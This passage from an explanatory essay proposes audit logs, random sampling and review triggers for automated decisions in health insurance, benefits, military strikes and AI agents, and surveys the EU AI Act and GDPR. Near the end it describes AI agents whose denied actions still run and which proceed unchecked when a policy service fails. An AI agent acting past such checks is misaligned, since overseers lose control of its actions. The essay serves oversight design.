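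Some of this is unavoidable, because the full log would show Iran how American intelligence finds targets and which sources it uses. But the age of the satellite image and the number of ignored warnings would reveal far less, and the press has already published much of this. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members and within seven months published a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages. It charged nobody with a crime, which many of the victims' supporters thought far too lenient. Still, the report shows that a military can explain a mistaken strike during a war.

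A better arrangement would give an inspector outside the chain of command direct access to the targeting logs and require the inspector to publish an unclassified account by a fixed date. The military could also file hashes of its logs with that inspector right after each day's strikes, without revealing anything about the targets.

### Choosing a trigger when nothing collides

A car's recorder needs a triggering event partly because it can't store everything. Insurers and welfare agencies rarely have that problem, so a trigger is mainly useful to them for deciding which records a person must read. If each of the 3.2 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 took 100 kilobytes, for example, the records would fit in 320 gigabytes, less than many laptops hold.

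| Setting | What to record every time | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| Health cover | The forecast, the treating doctor's advice, what the reviewer opened and for how long | A denial that contradicts the treating doctor; a successful appeal; a return to hospital or death within 30 days of cover ending |
| Benefits | The income data, the rule and its version, the calculation | A debt based on an estimate; a dispute; a tribunal ruling against the agency |
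| Military strikes | Who or what nominated the target, the date of each source, every warning and who dismissed it | Intelligence older than a set limit, before the strike; any credible report of civilian harm, after it |

Triggers based on complaints miss everyone who doesn't complain. To include these people, a regulator can also check cases at random. If it examined 400 out of 100,000 denials and found 80 to be wrong, the true share of wrong denials would probably be between 16 and 24 percent. We would learn more about nH Predict from such a sample than from any number of successful appeals. For Robodebt, a much smaller sample would have exposed the fault, because averaging income over the year produces false debts whenever someone's income changes sharply during it.

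Sampling works less well for strikes, because evidence about the dead may be in enemy territory. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. In Minab, someone also needed to check the target beforehand. A rule that blocked any target whose imagery was more than a year old until a named officer had reviewed it would have stopped the process, or at least identified who overrode the rule.

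Human signatures need testing too, because they can make an automated choice look like a considered one. Reviewing times provide some evidence, but a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. A regulator could add 50 files with obvious errors to a medical reviewer's queue and intercept the resulting letters before they reach patients. If the reviewer approves all 50, their signature provides no safeguard. With military targets, this test would be safe only in exercises.

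### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
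| 14 | Provider | Design it so that people can understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a suitable period, at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it; keep the logs it controls for at least six months; tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them |
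| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision that significantly harms someone |

These duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed most of them. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as deciding on benefits or recruiting staff. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Articles 73 and 86 kept the 2026 date, but they cover only high-risk systems, so they probably won't have much effect until the postponed definitions apply.

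Six months is too short a time to keep logs when harms are slow to emerge. Lokken's estate sued more than a year after his insurer stopped paying, and Australians received notices about income from several years earlier. Article 12 also specifies little about what a log should contain, except for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the log must identify the people who verified each result. Logs of decisions about benefits should identify those people too.

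Under Article 73, serious incidents include physical injury and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory benefits system could therefore trigger a report without an accident. But the provider has to notice the breach and connect it to its system, and it may not look for a harm spread thinly over thousands of people.

The act might not have covered any of the three cases above. It excludes systems used only for military purposes. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, as Robodebt did. The act covers the pricing of health insurance and AI used by or for public authorities to decide on healthcare, but a private insurer's decision to end someone's rehabilitation might fall outside both. Lawyers could argue, though, that a company running a public scheme acts for a public authority.

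An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, fills part of the gap. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whether or not the software counts as AI. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Before that, companies argued that a human signature at the end took them outside the rule. By the court's reasoning, a forecast that staff had to follow within 1 percent would probably count as the decision, even if a person signed the letter.

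### AI agents that act through software

An AI agent may issue refunds, delete files or cancel someone's appointment without a person choosing each step. Its harms can be as slow and scattered as those of a benefits system, and one task may involve software from several companies.

The Singapore Consensus, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote after an international meeting on AI safety, includes a companion report with ten principles for managing agents, among them auditability, traceable identity, legibility and human oversight. The consensus also calls for research on infrastructure that identifies and authenticates agents, so that people can trace the agents' actions. An audit trail showing that "agent 7" deleted a patient's file is of little use if nobody can tell who was running agent 7.

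The document sets out shared priorities but is not binding. It describes responsibility as shared among developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and says that no single actor can ensure an agent's safety. That is accurate, but a victim still needs one party to approach first. The organisation that gave the agent its permissions is usually the best choice, because it decided what the agent could access and can withdraw that access.

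More detailed proposals have come through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. One draft, Agent Audit Trail, would require each record to include the agent's identity, the type of action, the outcome and a trust level, and would link the records in a hash chain. Other drafts include the rule Shaw tested, which is to save each decision before announcing it. These drafts are not yet standards. Anybody can submit one, and it expires after six months.

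In the system that Shaw tested, each log entry contains the agent's request, the result of every rule checked, the version of the policy and a unique number that matches the entry to the request. It also records the policy's verdict separately from what the system allowed. In "observe" mode, which organisations can use to try out a policy, the log may show that the policy denied a $450 refund even though the agent paid it. An auditor who read only the verdict would wrongly conclude that the refund was not paid.

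The policy can also require a person's approval before the agent acts, which brings back the problem of approvers signing in a hurry. The log should then include what the approver saw, how long they had and what else they could have done. For agents, sensible triggers for a review include an action that can't be undone, a payment above a set limit, a denied action that ran anyway, and a gap in the record. Gaps deserve particular attention in Shaw's system because, by default, it lets an agent carry on when the decision service doesn't respond and leaves only a note that nobody checked the action.
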